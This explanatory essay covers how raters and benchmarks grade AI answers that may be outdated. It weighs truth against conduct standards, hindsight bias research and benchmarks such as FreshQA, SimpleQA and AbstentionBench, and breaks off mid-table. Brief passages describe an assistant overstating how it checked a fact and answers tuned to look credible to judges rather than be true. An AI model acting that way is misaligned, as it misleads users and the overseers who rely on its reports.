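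One exception to check for is a product that runs the search before it calls the model, as Prior and colleagues did for DeepSeek. The results are then part of the model's input, and the transcript contains no search request from the model. To judge an answer from such a product, the rater has to see everything the model received, including any text the product added to the user's question.

An assistant may also search and then misreport what it found. If it read only a two-line extract on the results page, it overstates its check by writing "according to the ministry's website". If it found a page from February naming Alder and wrote "as of today", it gave the date of the search as the date of the information. A rater can find both faults by comparing the answer with the text the search returned.

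## By which standard should a rater judge a model that could not know?

Suppose that on 1 May 2026, a user writing a formal letter asks an assistant who the transport minister is. The assistant can't browse, and its model's knowledge cutoff is 31 January. It answers, "Alder is the minister." Birch replaced Alder on 10 April, so the answer is false, but nothing in the model's training text could have revealed that. On 1 June, a rater has to grade the answer.

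The rater could apply any of four standards:

- **Truth on the grading date:** is the answer true when the rater checks it?
- **Truth at the cutoff:** was it true when the model's training text ended?
- **Reasonable conduct:** did the assistant respond sensibly, given what the model knew and which tools it had?
- **Two scores:** one grade for truth on the day the user asked, and a separate grade for conduct.

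The table gives the results for this answer and two others. In the third, the model has no news of a reshuffle but guesses that Birch, who was deputy minister in January, has the job by now.

| Standard | "Alder is the minister." | "Alder held the post in January, but that may have changed." | "Birch is the minister." (a guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth on the grading date | Fail | Disputed | Pass |
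| Truth at the cutoff | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Reasonable conduct | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Two scores | Fails both | Truth disputed, conduct passes | Truth passes, conduct fails |

### Judging by truth alone

Truth on the grading date is the easiest standard to apply. The rater looks up one fact, and two raters will normally agree on it. They don't need to know the model's cutoff, its tools or the date in its prompt, any of which a developer may keep private.

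If the user had asked on 1 March, however, "Alder" would have been true when the user read it, and the rater would still fail it in June. Judging the answer by the date of the question solves that problem but still rewards the guess. There was about a 6 percent chance that Alder had left by 1 May. If Birch was one of three likely successors, the chance that Birch was minister was about 2 percent. Yet the guess gets full marks, and "Alder", which had a 94 percent chance of being right, gets none. Guessing would score badly over hundreds of questions, but a rater judging one answer at a time still rewards the guesses that happen to be right.

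Judging answers by what was true at the cutoff avoids this problem. The model isn't penalized for missing what it couldn't have learned, and the grade doesn't depend on when the rater does the work. The standard also distinguishes "Alder" from "Cole", the minister until 2024, whom the model had no good reason to name. It is probably the right standard for measuring how well a model learned its training text.

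Judging answers by the facts at the model's cutoff is a bad standard for an assistant that people use. "Alder is the minister" would pass whether the user asked on 1 May or ten years later. An assistant that found the ministry's announcement by browsing and correctly answered "Birch" would be penalised, because Birch wasn't the minister on 31 January.

### Judging conduct

Under the conduct standard, the rater asks what a sensible person would have said if they knew the news up to January, knew it was now May, and couldn't look anything up. "Alder is the minister" falls short, because a 6 percent chance of wasting half an hour on a misaddressed letter justifies a warning that takes five seconds to read. The flagged version is about as good as the assistant could manage. These grades would be the same if the prime minister had kept Alder in the job, which is fair because the assistant had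 no influence on that decision and no news of it. If the assistant had been able to browse, the flagged version would fall short too.

Judging answers by what the model knew causes a problem when raters compare models. Suppose a model with a 2021 cutoff answers, "Cole was the minister in 2021, but that has probably changed, and the ministry's website will list the current one." This answer has no faults by that standard, so it gets the same full marks as the newer model's flagged answer, "Alder". A company could therefore get a perfect conduct score with a model that is years out of date.

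Keeping separate scores for truth and conduct solves this. The old model would score well on conduct and poorly on truth, and the lucky "Birch" would do the opposite. The scores also help the developer decide what to fix. False answers with good conduct suggest that the model needs newer training text or a search tool, while poor conduct suggests a problem with the model's habits.

Separate scores for truth and conduct don't settle which of two answers is better, and in training a rater often has to pick one or give a single number. To compare the guess, which passes on truth and fails on conduct, with the flagged "Alder", which passes on conduct, the rater has to weight the two scores. A rater who gives truth a heavy weight rewards luck again, and one who gives conduct a heavy weight again protects the old model.

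Even so, two scores are the best of the four options, because the weights can depend on the purpose. A company deciding whether a product is good enough to sell should weight truth heavily. When the grades will train a model, conduct should count for more if the model could not have known the fact, since training on old text would have produced "Birch" only by chance.

### Negligent falsehoods

The conduct standard needs a definition of "reasonable". *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) suggests that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This category is broader than lying and easier to assess. Showing that a person lied requires showing that they didn't believe the statement, and it isn't clear what would count as showing this for a language model. Negligence depends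 on what was likely and what was feasible. The paper also considers a standard against damaging falsehoods, but applying it would require tracing the consequences of each statement, which is difficult and expensive.

The law already has a way to decide which risks are unacceptable. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, describe the usual American test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person who failed to take a precaution is negligent if

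burden of the precaution < probability of the injury × size of the injury.

This has the same form as the earlier test for when a warning is worth including. Answering "Alder" without a flag is therefore negligent in the formal letter but not in a casual quiz, where a mistake wastes only seconds.

Feasibility is easy to misjudge when a fact is outdated. From its cutoff, the date in its prompt and the general knowledge that ministers change, the model could have recognised a risk of roughly 6 percent that its answer was out of date. The standard requires only that recognition, so the model's inability to identify Birch as the minister doesn't fully excuse the answer.

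Other cases are clearer. Calling Donald Trump the current president in December 2029 is negligent even for a model with a June 2028 cutoff, because the date alone is enough to tell that his term has ended. Vietnam abolished all its districts in July 2025. A model with a 2024 cutoff that named a Vietnamese ward's district just after that was wrong but not negligent, because the change was hard to foresee in 2024.

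Despite its name, the definition depends on how likely a statement is to be false, not on whether it is false. Read literally, it makes an unflagged "Alder" in the formal letter equally negligent whether or not Alder is still minister. That is consistent, but raters may find it hard to mark down a true answer.

The phrase "of the time" is also ambiguous. If raters compare an assistant with its contemporaries, many of which can search the web, a product without search falls short even when its model answered as well as it could without search. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge a company, and it fits Evans and colleagues' hope that standards will rise over time. It makes less sense when the grade is used to train the model, because training can't give the model a search tool. In that case, "feasible" should mean feasible for this model with the tools it had.

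An Alignment Forum post, *truthfulness standards and credibility*, objects that a standard of this kind in practice requires answers to seem credible to the judges, rather than to be true. The most efficient way to meet it is then to optimise for credibility. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The problem affects all four standards. A rater with a reference answer from February would mark "Alder" as true on 1 May. A rater who judged conduct by looking for a date would pass even an answer about the boiling point of water because it included "as of January 2026".

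### Users are harmed whoever is at fault

A user who writes to the wrong minister because of a model's answer loses half an hour whether the model was careless or uninformed. One could therefore argue that raters should grade every false answer as false, whatever the reason for the error.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of this is right. Suppose 1,000 users in different countries are writing the same kind of letter, and each asks the same question of an assistant whose information is three months old. In about 60 cases, the minister will have changed.

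- **Unflagged answers:** 60 users lose half an hour each, or 30 hours in total.
- **Flagged answers:** everyone spends five seconds reading the flag. If half the users then spend a minute checking, 30 users still write to the wrong person. The total is about 25 hours.
- **Searches:** everyone waits ten seconds, and if the searches always succeed, nobody writes to the wrong person. The total is under 3 hours.

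If the assistant had no search tool, all 1,000 flagged answers would get full marks for conduct. A company that recorded only conduct would see no reason to add search, although search would save its users about 22 hours. The objection is therefore a good argument for recording whether each answer was true on the day the user asked, regardless of what the model could have known.

The truth grade need not be the only one. In this example, the flag saves users about five hours even though it doesn't correct any outdated names. A rater who gives every false "Alder" a zero, flagged or not, ignores that benefit. And if the developer can't add search, the flag is the only improvement available.

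### Does silence beat an outdated answer?

In the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

On 1 May, "I don't know who the minister is" ranks third, "Alder, but I may be out of date" seems to rank fourth, and "Alder is the minister" ranks last because it is confident and wrong. But Anthropic tells Claude to give its latest information from before the cutoff and note that it may be outdated, so answering only "I don't know" would break that rule. Raters using these two texts could therefore rank the hedged answer and "I don't know" in opposite orders.

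Whether they would do so for the dated version, "Alder held the post in January, but that may have changed", depends on how they classify it. It is no answer with extra information, because the assistant declines to say who is minister now and adds a true statement about January. It therefore belongs in third place or a little higher. Some raters might call it a hedged right answer because everything in it is true, and others a hedged wrong answer because the user asked about May and "Alder" is the wrong name for May, but both readings overlook that the assistant declined to name the current minister.

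On this reading, the two texts don't conflict over properly dated claims. The extra information could still do harm, because people may act on the name and ignore the flag, as many did with hedged answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If the assistant had only said that it didn't know, the letter writer would have had to look the name up. OpenAI's preference for no answer over a hedged mistake is therefore reasonable when the fact is easy to look up and a mistake would be harmful.

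The undated version, "Alder, but I may be out of date", is harder to defend. It suggests that Alder is probably still minister, which is wrong on 1 May, yet it satisfies Anthropic's wording, so the texts seem to conflict. On 1 March, the same words would have been a hedged right answer, which ranks second and well above no answer. Whether a rater sees a conflict therefore depends on whether the prime minister replaced Alder in April.

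This happens because OpenAI ranks results, while Anthropic tells Claude what to do before anyone knows the result. To compare them, one has to turn the ranking into advice for a model that is still uncertain. Let p be the chance that the old fact still holds, g the benefit of a hedged right answer compared with silence, and w the harm of a hedged wrong answer compared with silence. Hedging is better than silence on average when

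p × g > (1 − p) × w, or equivalently w/g < p/(1 − p).

For a minister three months after the cutoff, the probability p that the name is right is 0.94, so p/(1 − p) is about 16. The assistant should give the name with a hedge unless a hedged wrong answer does at least 16 times as much harm as a hedged right answer does good. This threshold falls to about 2.2 after 18 months and about 0.6 after four years. OpenAI's ranking gives the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, so a rater can't use it to calculate when an assistant should stay silent.

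With plausible values, the two companies' rules mostly agree. Getting a minister's name wrong does little harm, so a hedged answer is better than none while the information is fairly fresh. Giving no answer is better for the dose of a child's medicine, because an error there does enormous harm, and here Anthropic also tells Claude not to give a number from memory. The rules would differ most on old information with moderate stakes, where Anthropic's general rule still tells Claude to give the last known fact.

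### How knowing the outcome distorts a grade

To judge the model's conduct, a rater has to estimate how risky the answer would have looked on 1 May to someone with news only up to January. That is difficult for a rater who has just looked up the minister and found that it is Birch.

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after something has happened, how likely or foreseeable it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for a related effect, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds the decision-maker faced.

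Researchers asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose to operate on a man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the eight students who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but they had still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

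In another of their experiments, 111 students considered whether to let a classmate place bets for them. The classmate first drew a card from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then one from an ordinary deck. When both draws won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate decide and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 less, although the classmate had made the same choices. A rater might likewise come to trust a model that guesses "Birch" and happens to be right.

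*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation test with 692 people online. Each person saw only one outcome, as a rater usually does. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most people apparently think that outcomes should count, although the researchers asked only after revealing the outcome. Unless told otherwise, raters would probably grade by outcome and see nothing wrong with it.

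Kamin and Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight in a mock negligence case with 76 students. A city had to decide whether to pay a bridge operator $100,000 to work through the winter and prevent a possible flood that would cause $1 million in damage. Under Hand's formula, the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Of the students who heard the evidence before any flood, 24 percent would have hired the operator. Of those who heard nearly the same evidence after a flood, 57 percent said the city should have done so.

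In one version of the trial, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to think of other ways events could have turned out, but this made almost no difference. Of the students who heard the warning, 56.0 percent held the city liable, compared with 57.7 percent of those who did not hear it. The groups had only about 25 students each, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result gives no reason to rely on a rubric line such as "don't be influenced by later events".

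When an answer may be outdated, the bias would lead raters to fail some acceptable answers and pass some unacceptable ones. A rater who knows that Birch has replaced Alder as minister may feel that a reshuffle was always likely, and so fail an unflagged "Alder" in a casual quiz where no flag was needed. A rater who finds that Alder is still minister may pass an unflagged answer in a formal letter, even though the answer needed a flag there.

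### Which corrections help

Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, tried three remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, a farmer houses fruit pickers near a river and spends the flood-protection budget on new kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others that it flooded and killed a worker and two children. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

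| What participants did or read | Chance of a flood | Farmer's negligence | Farmer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Estimated the chance before learning the outcome | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which happened | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Read an expert's statement that the chance was 5 percent | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The expert's statement worked best for estimates of the chance of a flood, but reading both endings did more to equalise judgments of negligence, which are closer to what a rater of conduct has to decide. Kneer and Skoczen's conclusion that the expert's statement worked best therefore doesn't hold for negligence. The remaining effects on negligence were small enough to be due to chance, but may not have been zero. A second story, about a driver speeding through an intersection, gave broadly similar results.

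The judge's instruction in Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial was similar to having people read both endings, but it failed, probably because the judge only asked people to imagine other outcomes, whereas Kneer and Skoczen wrote one out for them. When participants compared the lucky and unlucky farmers, about four in five rated them as equally negligent. So most people seem to agree, on reflection, that the outcome shouldn't affect this judgment.

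A rating form could use both better remedies. It could include the chance of a change since the cutoff, about 6 percent, and a matching case in which the assistant gave the same answer and the minister stayed in office. The rater would then have to grade the assistant's conduct the same in both cases or explain the difference.

### Grading conduct before looking up the answer

A simpler method is for the rater to grade the model's conduct before learning whether the answer was true. For this grade, the rater sees the question and its date, the answer, the model's cutoff, the tools it had and a transcript of any searches. Once the grade is final, the rater looks up the minister and grades the truth of the answer. Anthropic's rule on officeholders suits this order because the rule doesn't depend on who holds the office.

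This should work better than the weakest remedy in the table, where people estimated the chance of a flood in advance but judged the farmer's negligence afterwards, because here the judgment itself comes before the outcome. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved people grading AI answers.

Hiding the outcome won't work for a rater who already follows the country's politics. The developer could have different people assign the two grades and choose someone from another country to judge conduct. Raters could also guess the outcome if the developer sent them only answers that users had complained about, but developers can avoid this by mixing in answers that are still true. Legal scholars have proposed separate trials for negligence and damages to keep the outcome from the jury, but Kamin and Rachlinski point out that jurors would almost certainly realise there had been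 an accident.

With an AI grader, the developer can leave the reference answer out of the input for the conduct grade. The experiments don't show whether AI graders have the same bias as people, but withholding the answer has no downside. It works only if the grader didn't already learn the outcome in training, and a grader with a June 2026 cutoff may know about Birch.

When a rater lacks information, an outcome can still be legitimate evidence about conduct. Baron and Hershey accept this for cases where the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose an assistant with browsing answers "Alder" on 1 May and the rater can't see the transcript. The correct answer had been on the ministry's website for three weeks, so the false answer is good evidence that the assistant either didn't search or misread what it found. If the rater can see the transcript, it shows whether the assistant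 searched and what it found, so the outcome adds nothing. Courts face the same problem and, according to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, they handle it inconsistently.

Outcomes from many answers can also be used to correct estimates. If 20 percent of answers about ministers turned out to be stale after three months, and the estimate on the form was 6 percent, the developer should raise the estimate for the next round of grading. The conduct grade for "Alder" should stay the same, because the assistant didn't have those results when it answered.

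## How have existing guidelines and benchmarks graded outdated answers?

No public guide for rating AI answers appears to give a clear rule for grading outdated ones. The closest written instructions are for raters of search results. Benchmarks, the standard question sets for testing models, do have rules, but these conflict. An answer flagged as possibly outdated can fail in one benchmark and be the ideal response in another.

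### What companies tell human raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on people's ratings of whether its answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Truthfulness alone doesn't specify the date on which a claim must be true, so two raters could both apply it to "Alder is the minister" and disagree.

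DeepMind broke its goals for Sparrow, a chatbot that could look things up, into detailed rules. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Sparrow correctly cited evidence for 78 percent of factual questions. A correct citation can still support a stale answer, since a page from February fully supports the answer "Alder" even if the user asks in May.

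Google gives its search raters explicit instructions about age. Under Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025), each result can get two ratings. Needs Met measures how well the result serves the person searching, and Page Quality measures the page itself. Four kinds of query call for recent results:

- breaking news, such as "tornado";
- recurring events, such as "olympics" or "elections";
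- current information, such as "population of paris" or the price of a flight;
- products, such as "iphone", where the user probably wants the latest model.

For these queries, raters should call outdated pages "stale" and give them low Needs Met ratings, or the lowest rating if the page is useless. A stale page can still have a high Page Quality rating, for example if it belongs to a reputable newspaper's archive.

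How quickly a page becomes stale depends on its subject. In Google's examples, a report on Los Angeles traffic is useless after one day, and a 2006 article on arthritis is "extremely stale" because old medical news can be dangerous. No page about Franklin D. Roosevelt's date of birth is stale. Raters also have to be careful with dates because some websites always display the current date. Google suggests looking up old copies of a page in the Internet Archive.

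Under these rules, a newspaper article from January naming Alder would get a low Needs Met rating on 1 May but could keep a high Page Quality rating. The two ratings resemble separate scores for truth and conduct, but unlike the newspaper, the assistant was answering a question in May and could have warned the user. Google's section on freshness has no instruction about such warnings.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reports that the September 2025 edition of the guidelines added examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. The new examples seem to mirror older ones for other search features, so they probably don't add a rule for stale AI answers. The ratings are also used differently from grades in training. According to Google's *Search quality rater guidelines update* (2023),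 they help Google evaluate its ranking systems but don't directly influence ranking.

### Demanding the current answer

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a benchmark in which the right answer is whatever is true on the day of the test. Its questions are split equally between those whose answers almost never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year, and those with false premises. The researchers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, gave each question a date for its next review, and promised regular updates.

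FreshLLMs grades answers in two modes. Relaxed grading checks the main answer and tolerates errors in minor details, while strict grading requires every claim to be accurate and up to date. Both modes give credit only for "a confident and definitive answer" or one that makes the right answer obvious.

Strict grading has a special rule for staleness flags. An answer with a warning that it may be outdated gets credit only if it is evident that the fact hasn't changed. Two of the researchers' examples show how this works:

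- Asked how many countries belong to the United Nations, a model answered that there were 193 as of its cutoff in September 2021. The number was still 193. The answer passes Relaxed grading but fails Strict, because a reader can't tell whether it is still current.
- Asked who was the first footballer to score 100 international goals, a model gave the same kind of opening and named Ali Daei. This passes both, because nobody else can become the first.

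The answer "193" alone would have passed both modes under the same rules. Strict grading therefore penalises a model for adding a true and useful date to a correct answer.

When the fact has changed, an answer flagged as possibly outdated still fails in both modes because the main answer is wrong. Declining to confirm a user's claim can fail too. One question asked how much longer the basketball player Brittney Griner would spend in a Russian prison, although Russia had released her in 2022. The model replied that it had no information to suggest she was in one. This reply was honest, but it fails in both modes because it isn't definitive.

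A model with outdated information can also answer correctly by luck. Vu and colleagues point out that *Succession* had won the most recent Emmy for best drama when they wrote, and had also won in 2020. A model trained in 2021 could name the right show without knowing about the later win.

In April 2023, the models the researchers tested without search scored between 0.8 and 32.0 percent under Strict grading and between 0.8 and 46.4 percent under Relaxed. The researchers treat the gap between a model's two scores as a measure of hallucination, or invented information. This is misleading for ChatGPT and GPT-4, because many of their answers opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff date" and some of those would have failed Strict grading only because of that phrase. The researchers also mention refusals as a cause of the gap, but refusals fail under both modes, so they can't explain it.

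Giving GPT-4 dated search results raised its score by 32.6 percentage points under Relaxed grading and 49.0 under Strict. The gain may have been larger under Strict because the model no longer needed to mention its cutoff, though fewer errors in the details would have the same effect. The scores are far too old to describe current assistants, but anyone who uses the Strict rules today will still penalise answers for mentioning a cutoff.

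### Leaving changing facts out

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, took the opposite approach with OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions meant to have answers that never change. A question about a character's partner in a television series, for example, had to name the season. Writers couldn't fix a question by adding "as of 2023", because the researchers thought this would make the dataset contrived. A second person answered each question independently and judged whether its answer would stay the same. The researchers removed questions if the two answers disagreed or the second person thought the answer could change.

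Every question also had to be answerable by 31 December 2023. This allows a fair comparison between models with later cutoffs, but puts models with earlier ones at a disadvantage. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested, has a stated cutoff of October 2023, so it couldn't have learned the answer to a question about events in November 2023.

An AI grader compares each answer with the reference and chooses one of three grades:

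- **Correct:** the answer contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the answer contradicts the reference, even with a hedge.
- **Not attempted:** the answer doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it.

The grader's instructions include an example of an answer that warns it may become outdated. In response to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, the answer suggests "James" and advises the user to check because "this could change over time". Under the instructions, the grader should mark this answer incorrect. That is the right grade for this question, since the name is wrong and the warning gives a false reason for doubting it.

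The same instructions would work less well for facts that change. On 1 May, "Alder, but I may be out of date" would be graded incorrect. "Alder held the post in January" doesn't contradict "Birch", so by the definitions it counts as not attempted, but an AI grader could easily mark it incorrect because the names differ.

In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2 percent of the questions correctly and declined 1.0 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 percent correctly and declined 35.0 percent. The best model, o1-preview, answered 42.7 percent correctly. Scores like these measure how well a model recalls settled facts, so a high score doesn't show that an assistant is reliable on current facts.

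### Rewarding a model for holding back

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models hold back from a definite answer when they should. It draws on 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One of its six categories, "stale", covers questions about events after a model's training.

The researchers compared the FreshQA versions of 28 October and 18 December 2024 to find stale questions. They expected the model to abstain if the reference answer had changed between the two versions, and to answer otherwise.

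An AI grader then decides whether the model abstained. For questions whose answers change with time, its instructions accept either a statement that the model lacks current information or "an approximate answer" with a disclaimer about the cutoff. So "Alder" is a proper abstention only with a disclaimer such as "but my information ends in January". The grader ignores accuracy at this stage, so "Cole, but my information ends in January" would also count, even though Cole left office in 2024.

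Comparing two versions can also penalize sensible warnings. If a fact changed in March 2024, both versions of FreshQA have the new answer, so the benchmark requires it even from a model with a 2023 cutoff. If that model warns that its information is old, the benchmark records an unnecessary abstention. The same happens when an officeholder could easily have changed but didn't, because the label depends on events after the model's cutoff.

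Other researchers have also had trouble finding models' cutoff dates. Prior and colleagues left DeepSeek out of their questions on German laws amended after the cutoff because they found no reliable public cutoff date for it. *BlindToChange* (2026), a test of whether AI agents look for changes in facts, includes each model's cutoff in its system prompt. If the provider doesn't report one, the test uses January 2026, the latest cutoff among the models tested. For a model whose training text ended earlier, that date would be too late, and a flag based on it would be wrong.

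Qwen2.5 32B had the best average across all AbstentionBench categories, abstaining on 71 percent of the questions where it should have. GPT-4o averaged 69 percent. On stale questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 95 percent on the full benchmark but 74 percent on a smaller version for quick tests, so the result depends heavily on which questions are included. Models that answered more FreshQA questions correctly tended to abstain less on the questions whose answers had changed. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

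The researchers also tried a system prompt instructing models to answer as "a highly informed individual in December 2023" would, wording close to Anthropic's cutoff paragraph. With this prompt, models abstained more often when they should, without many more unnecessary abstentions. But the prompt also included instructions to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and to ask for clarification, so the improvement can't be credited to the cutoff wording alone.

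### The same answer under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to two answers from a model with a January 2026 cutoff. The bare answer is "Alder is the minister." The flagged answer is "As of my knowledge cutoff in January 2026, Alder was the minister." Alder is still in office on 1 March, and Birch has the job on 1 May. The AbstentionBench entries are based on the assumption that the reference answer changed only in the 1 May case.

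| Rules | Bare, 1 March | Flagged, 1 March | Bare, 1 May | Flagged, 1 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, Relaxed | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| FreshQA, Strict | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| SimpleQA's grader | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted, or incorrect |
| AbstentionBench | Rightly answered | Wrongly held back | Wrongly answered | Rightly held back |

Only AbstentionBench treats the flagged answer as ideal on 1 May, and it counts the same answer as a mistake on 1 March. Strict grading fails the flagged answer on both days. Tuning an assistant for a high Strict score would therefore encourage the opposite habit from tuning it for AbstentionBench.

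The benchmarks also reduce each answer to one main grade. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes five separate labels for legal answers. One example asks whether the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still governs abortion restrictions in 2026. The US Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, so a "yes" answer describes a real former standard but gets the current law wrong. Separate labels can record both facts, whereas a single "incorrect" would group this answer with an invented case. In another example, a needless refusal passes four labels and fails the fifth because the user still lacks the needed correction.

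### A rubric for each question

OpenAI's tests of the Model Spec have a separate rubric for each prompt, so OpenAI did not need a single rule for all questions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of the Spec. Each prompt is a short conversation, and its rubric defines compliance for that case. In the published example, a developer has set up a bot that may reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies.

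GPT-5 Thinking receives the whole Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the response from 1 to 7. OpenAI takes the median of five scores and counts 6 or 7 as compliant. To check the rubrics, researchers wrote sample responses, had people label them compliant or not, and compared those labels with the grader's results.

| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
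| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These scores are averages over the whole Spec and are not weighted by how important or common a situation is. The announcement includes no example about outdated information and no score for it. The prompts cover every section of the Spec on text conversations, including the one on uncertainty, but average fewer than three per clause. That section lists outdated information as one of several causes of uncertainty, so at most a handful of prompts are likely to be about it.

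A rubric for a stale answer would also need more than the haiku rubric does. The grader would have to know the question date, the model's cutoff and whether the model could search, and the standard inputs include these only if someone writes them into the conversation or the rubric. The rubric would also need wording that stays correct when the minister changes, such as "a compliant response gives the last known minister, with a date, and suggests checking", because "a compliant response names Birch" becomes wrong at the next reshuffle.

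### When the reference answer is out of date

Many benchmarks have no protection against outdated reference answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular benchmarks and found that between 24 and 64 percent of their time-sensitive reference answers were outdated by 19 July 2025. SelfAware, from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" gets no credit.

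The researchers used an AI model to pick out the time-sensitive questions. They then looked up today's answers with an automated search of Wikipedia and the web. That gave them three answers to compare for each question: the benchmark's reference, the current answer and the tested model's answer. They defined three measures:

- **Dataset Drift Score:** the share of questions on which the reference differs from the current answer.
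- **Evaluation Misleading Rate:** the share on which the model gives the current answer and the reference is different, so that the model loses credit for being right.
- **Temporal Alignment Gap:** the share on which the model matches the current answer, minus the share on which it matches the reference.

The table gives the first two. The misleading rate is a range over eight models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o mini. Both columns are percentages of the time-sensitive questions, not of the whole benchmark.

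| Benchmark | Released | Drift score | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

The gap is harder to interpret, because a gap near zero doesn't mean that the grades are reliable. When the model, the reference and the current answer all agree, the question adds equally to both shares and cancels out. The gap therefore equals the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which the model gives the outdated reference answer. If, out of 100 questions, 12 current answers lose credit and 10 outdated answers gain it, the gap is only 2 points, although the benchmark has graded 22 answers wrongly. The gap was positive in 70 percent of the comparisons, meaning that the model's answers matched the current answers more often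 than the benchmark's.

BoolQ's score of 64 percent is probably too high. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guesses would match the reference about half the time. It would be surprising if the true answers to nearly two-thirds of the questions had reversed in six years. Much of the figure seems more likely to come from a mismatch between the benchmark's yes-or-no format and the search's answers. People who checked a sample found that the search had correctly reported its evidence only 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes add some error to every row.

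Age doesn't explain the other scores either. TriviaQA is five years older than TruthfulQA but has almost the same drift. Natural Questions has less drift than the newer SelfAware. The kind of question matters more than the year of release, as one would expect if some facts change much faster than others.

The researchers found higher misleading rates for GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B, and suggest that newer models are affected more because they give more current answers. But their search system used GPT-4o mini to extract the current answers and Qwen2.5 14B to decide when to keep searching, so the two models' answers may match "current" answers that the models helped to produce. Llama 3.2 3B came out two months after GPT-4o mini and had much lower rates, which also counts against release date as the explanation, though it is a small model.

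The main finding still holds. Outdated references cause graders to mark correct answers wrong, as the SelfAware example shows without statistics. Old supporting text makes the problem worse. Giving Qwen2.5 7B the passage that BoolQ supplies with each question changed the gap from 2.7 points in favour of current answers to 12.2 points in favour of the outdated references.

### AI graders have cutoffs too

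An AI grader with a January 2026 cutoff was trained on text that names Alder as minister. Without a reference answer or search, it may mark "Birch" wrong. A current reference should prevent this, but only if the grader uses it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which AI graders often ignored a wrong reference answer. This helps when the reference is wrong, but a grader could also reject a correct reference that is newer than its training text.

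AI graders can still do well when they have good references and clear criteria. The automatic grader for FreshQA, which receives a list of valid answers, agreed with the human raters on about 96 percent of verdicts in both modes. In *BlindToChange*, a person who couldn't see the AI grader's labels gave the same label in 794 of 800 cases. The hardest answers to judge there mentioned the person affected by a change and also noted the update, much like "Alder was minister until April, when Birch took over."

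Shah and colleagues tested whether a dated record of replacements helps AI graders notice when an answer cites a standard that is no longer in force. They used 48 technical internet standards, each of which a later standard had replaced. Four graders each saw a question with a date, an answer citing the old standard, and the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. With only these texts, the graders each caught between 31 and 46 of the 48 outdated citations. With a correct record of which standard replaced which, they each caught 47 or 48. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48.

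The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed those old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each grader caught.

| AI grader | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
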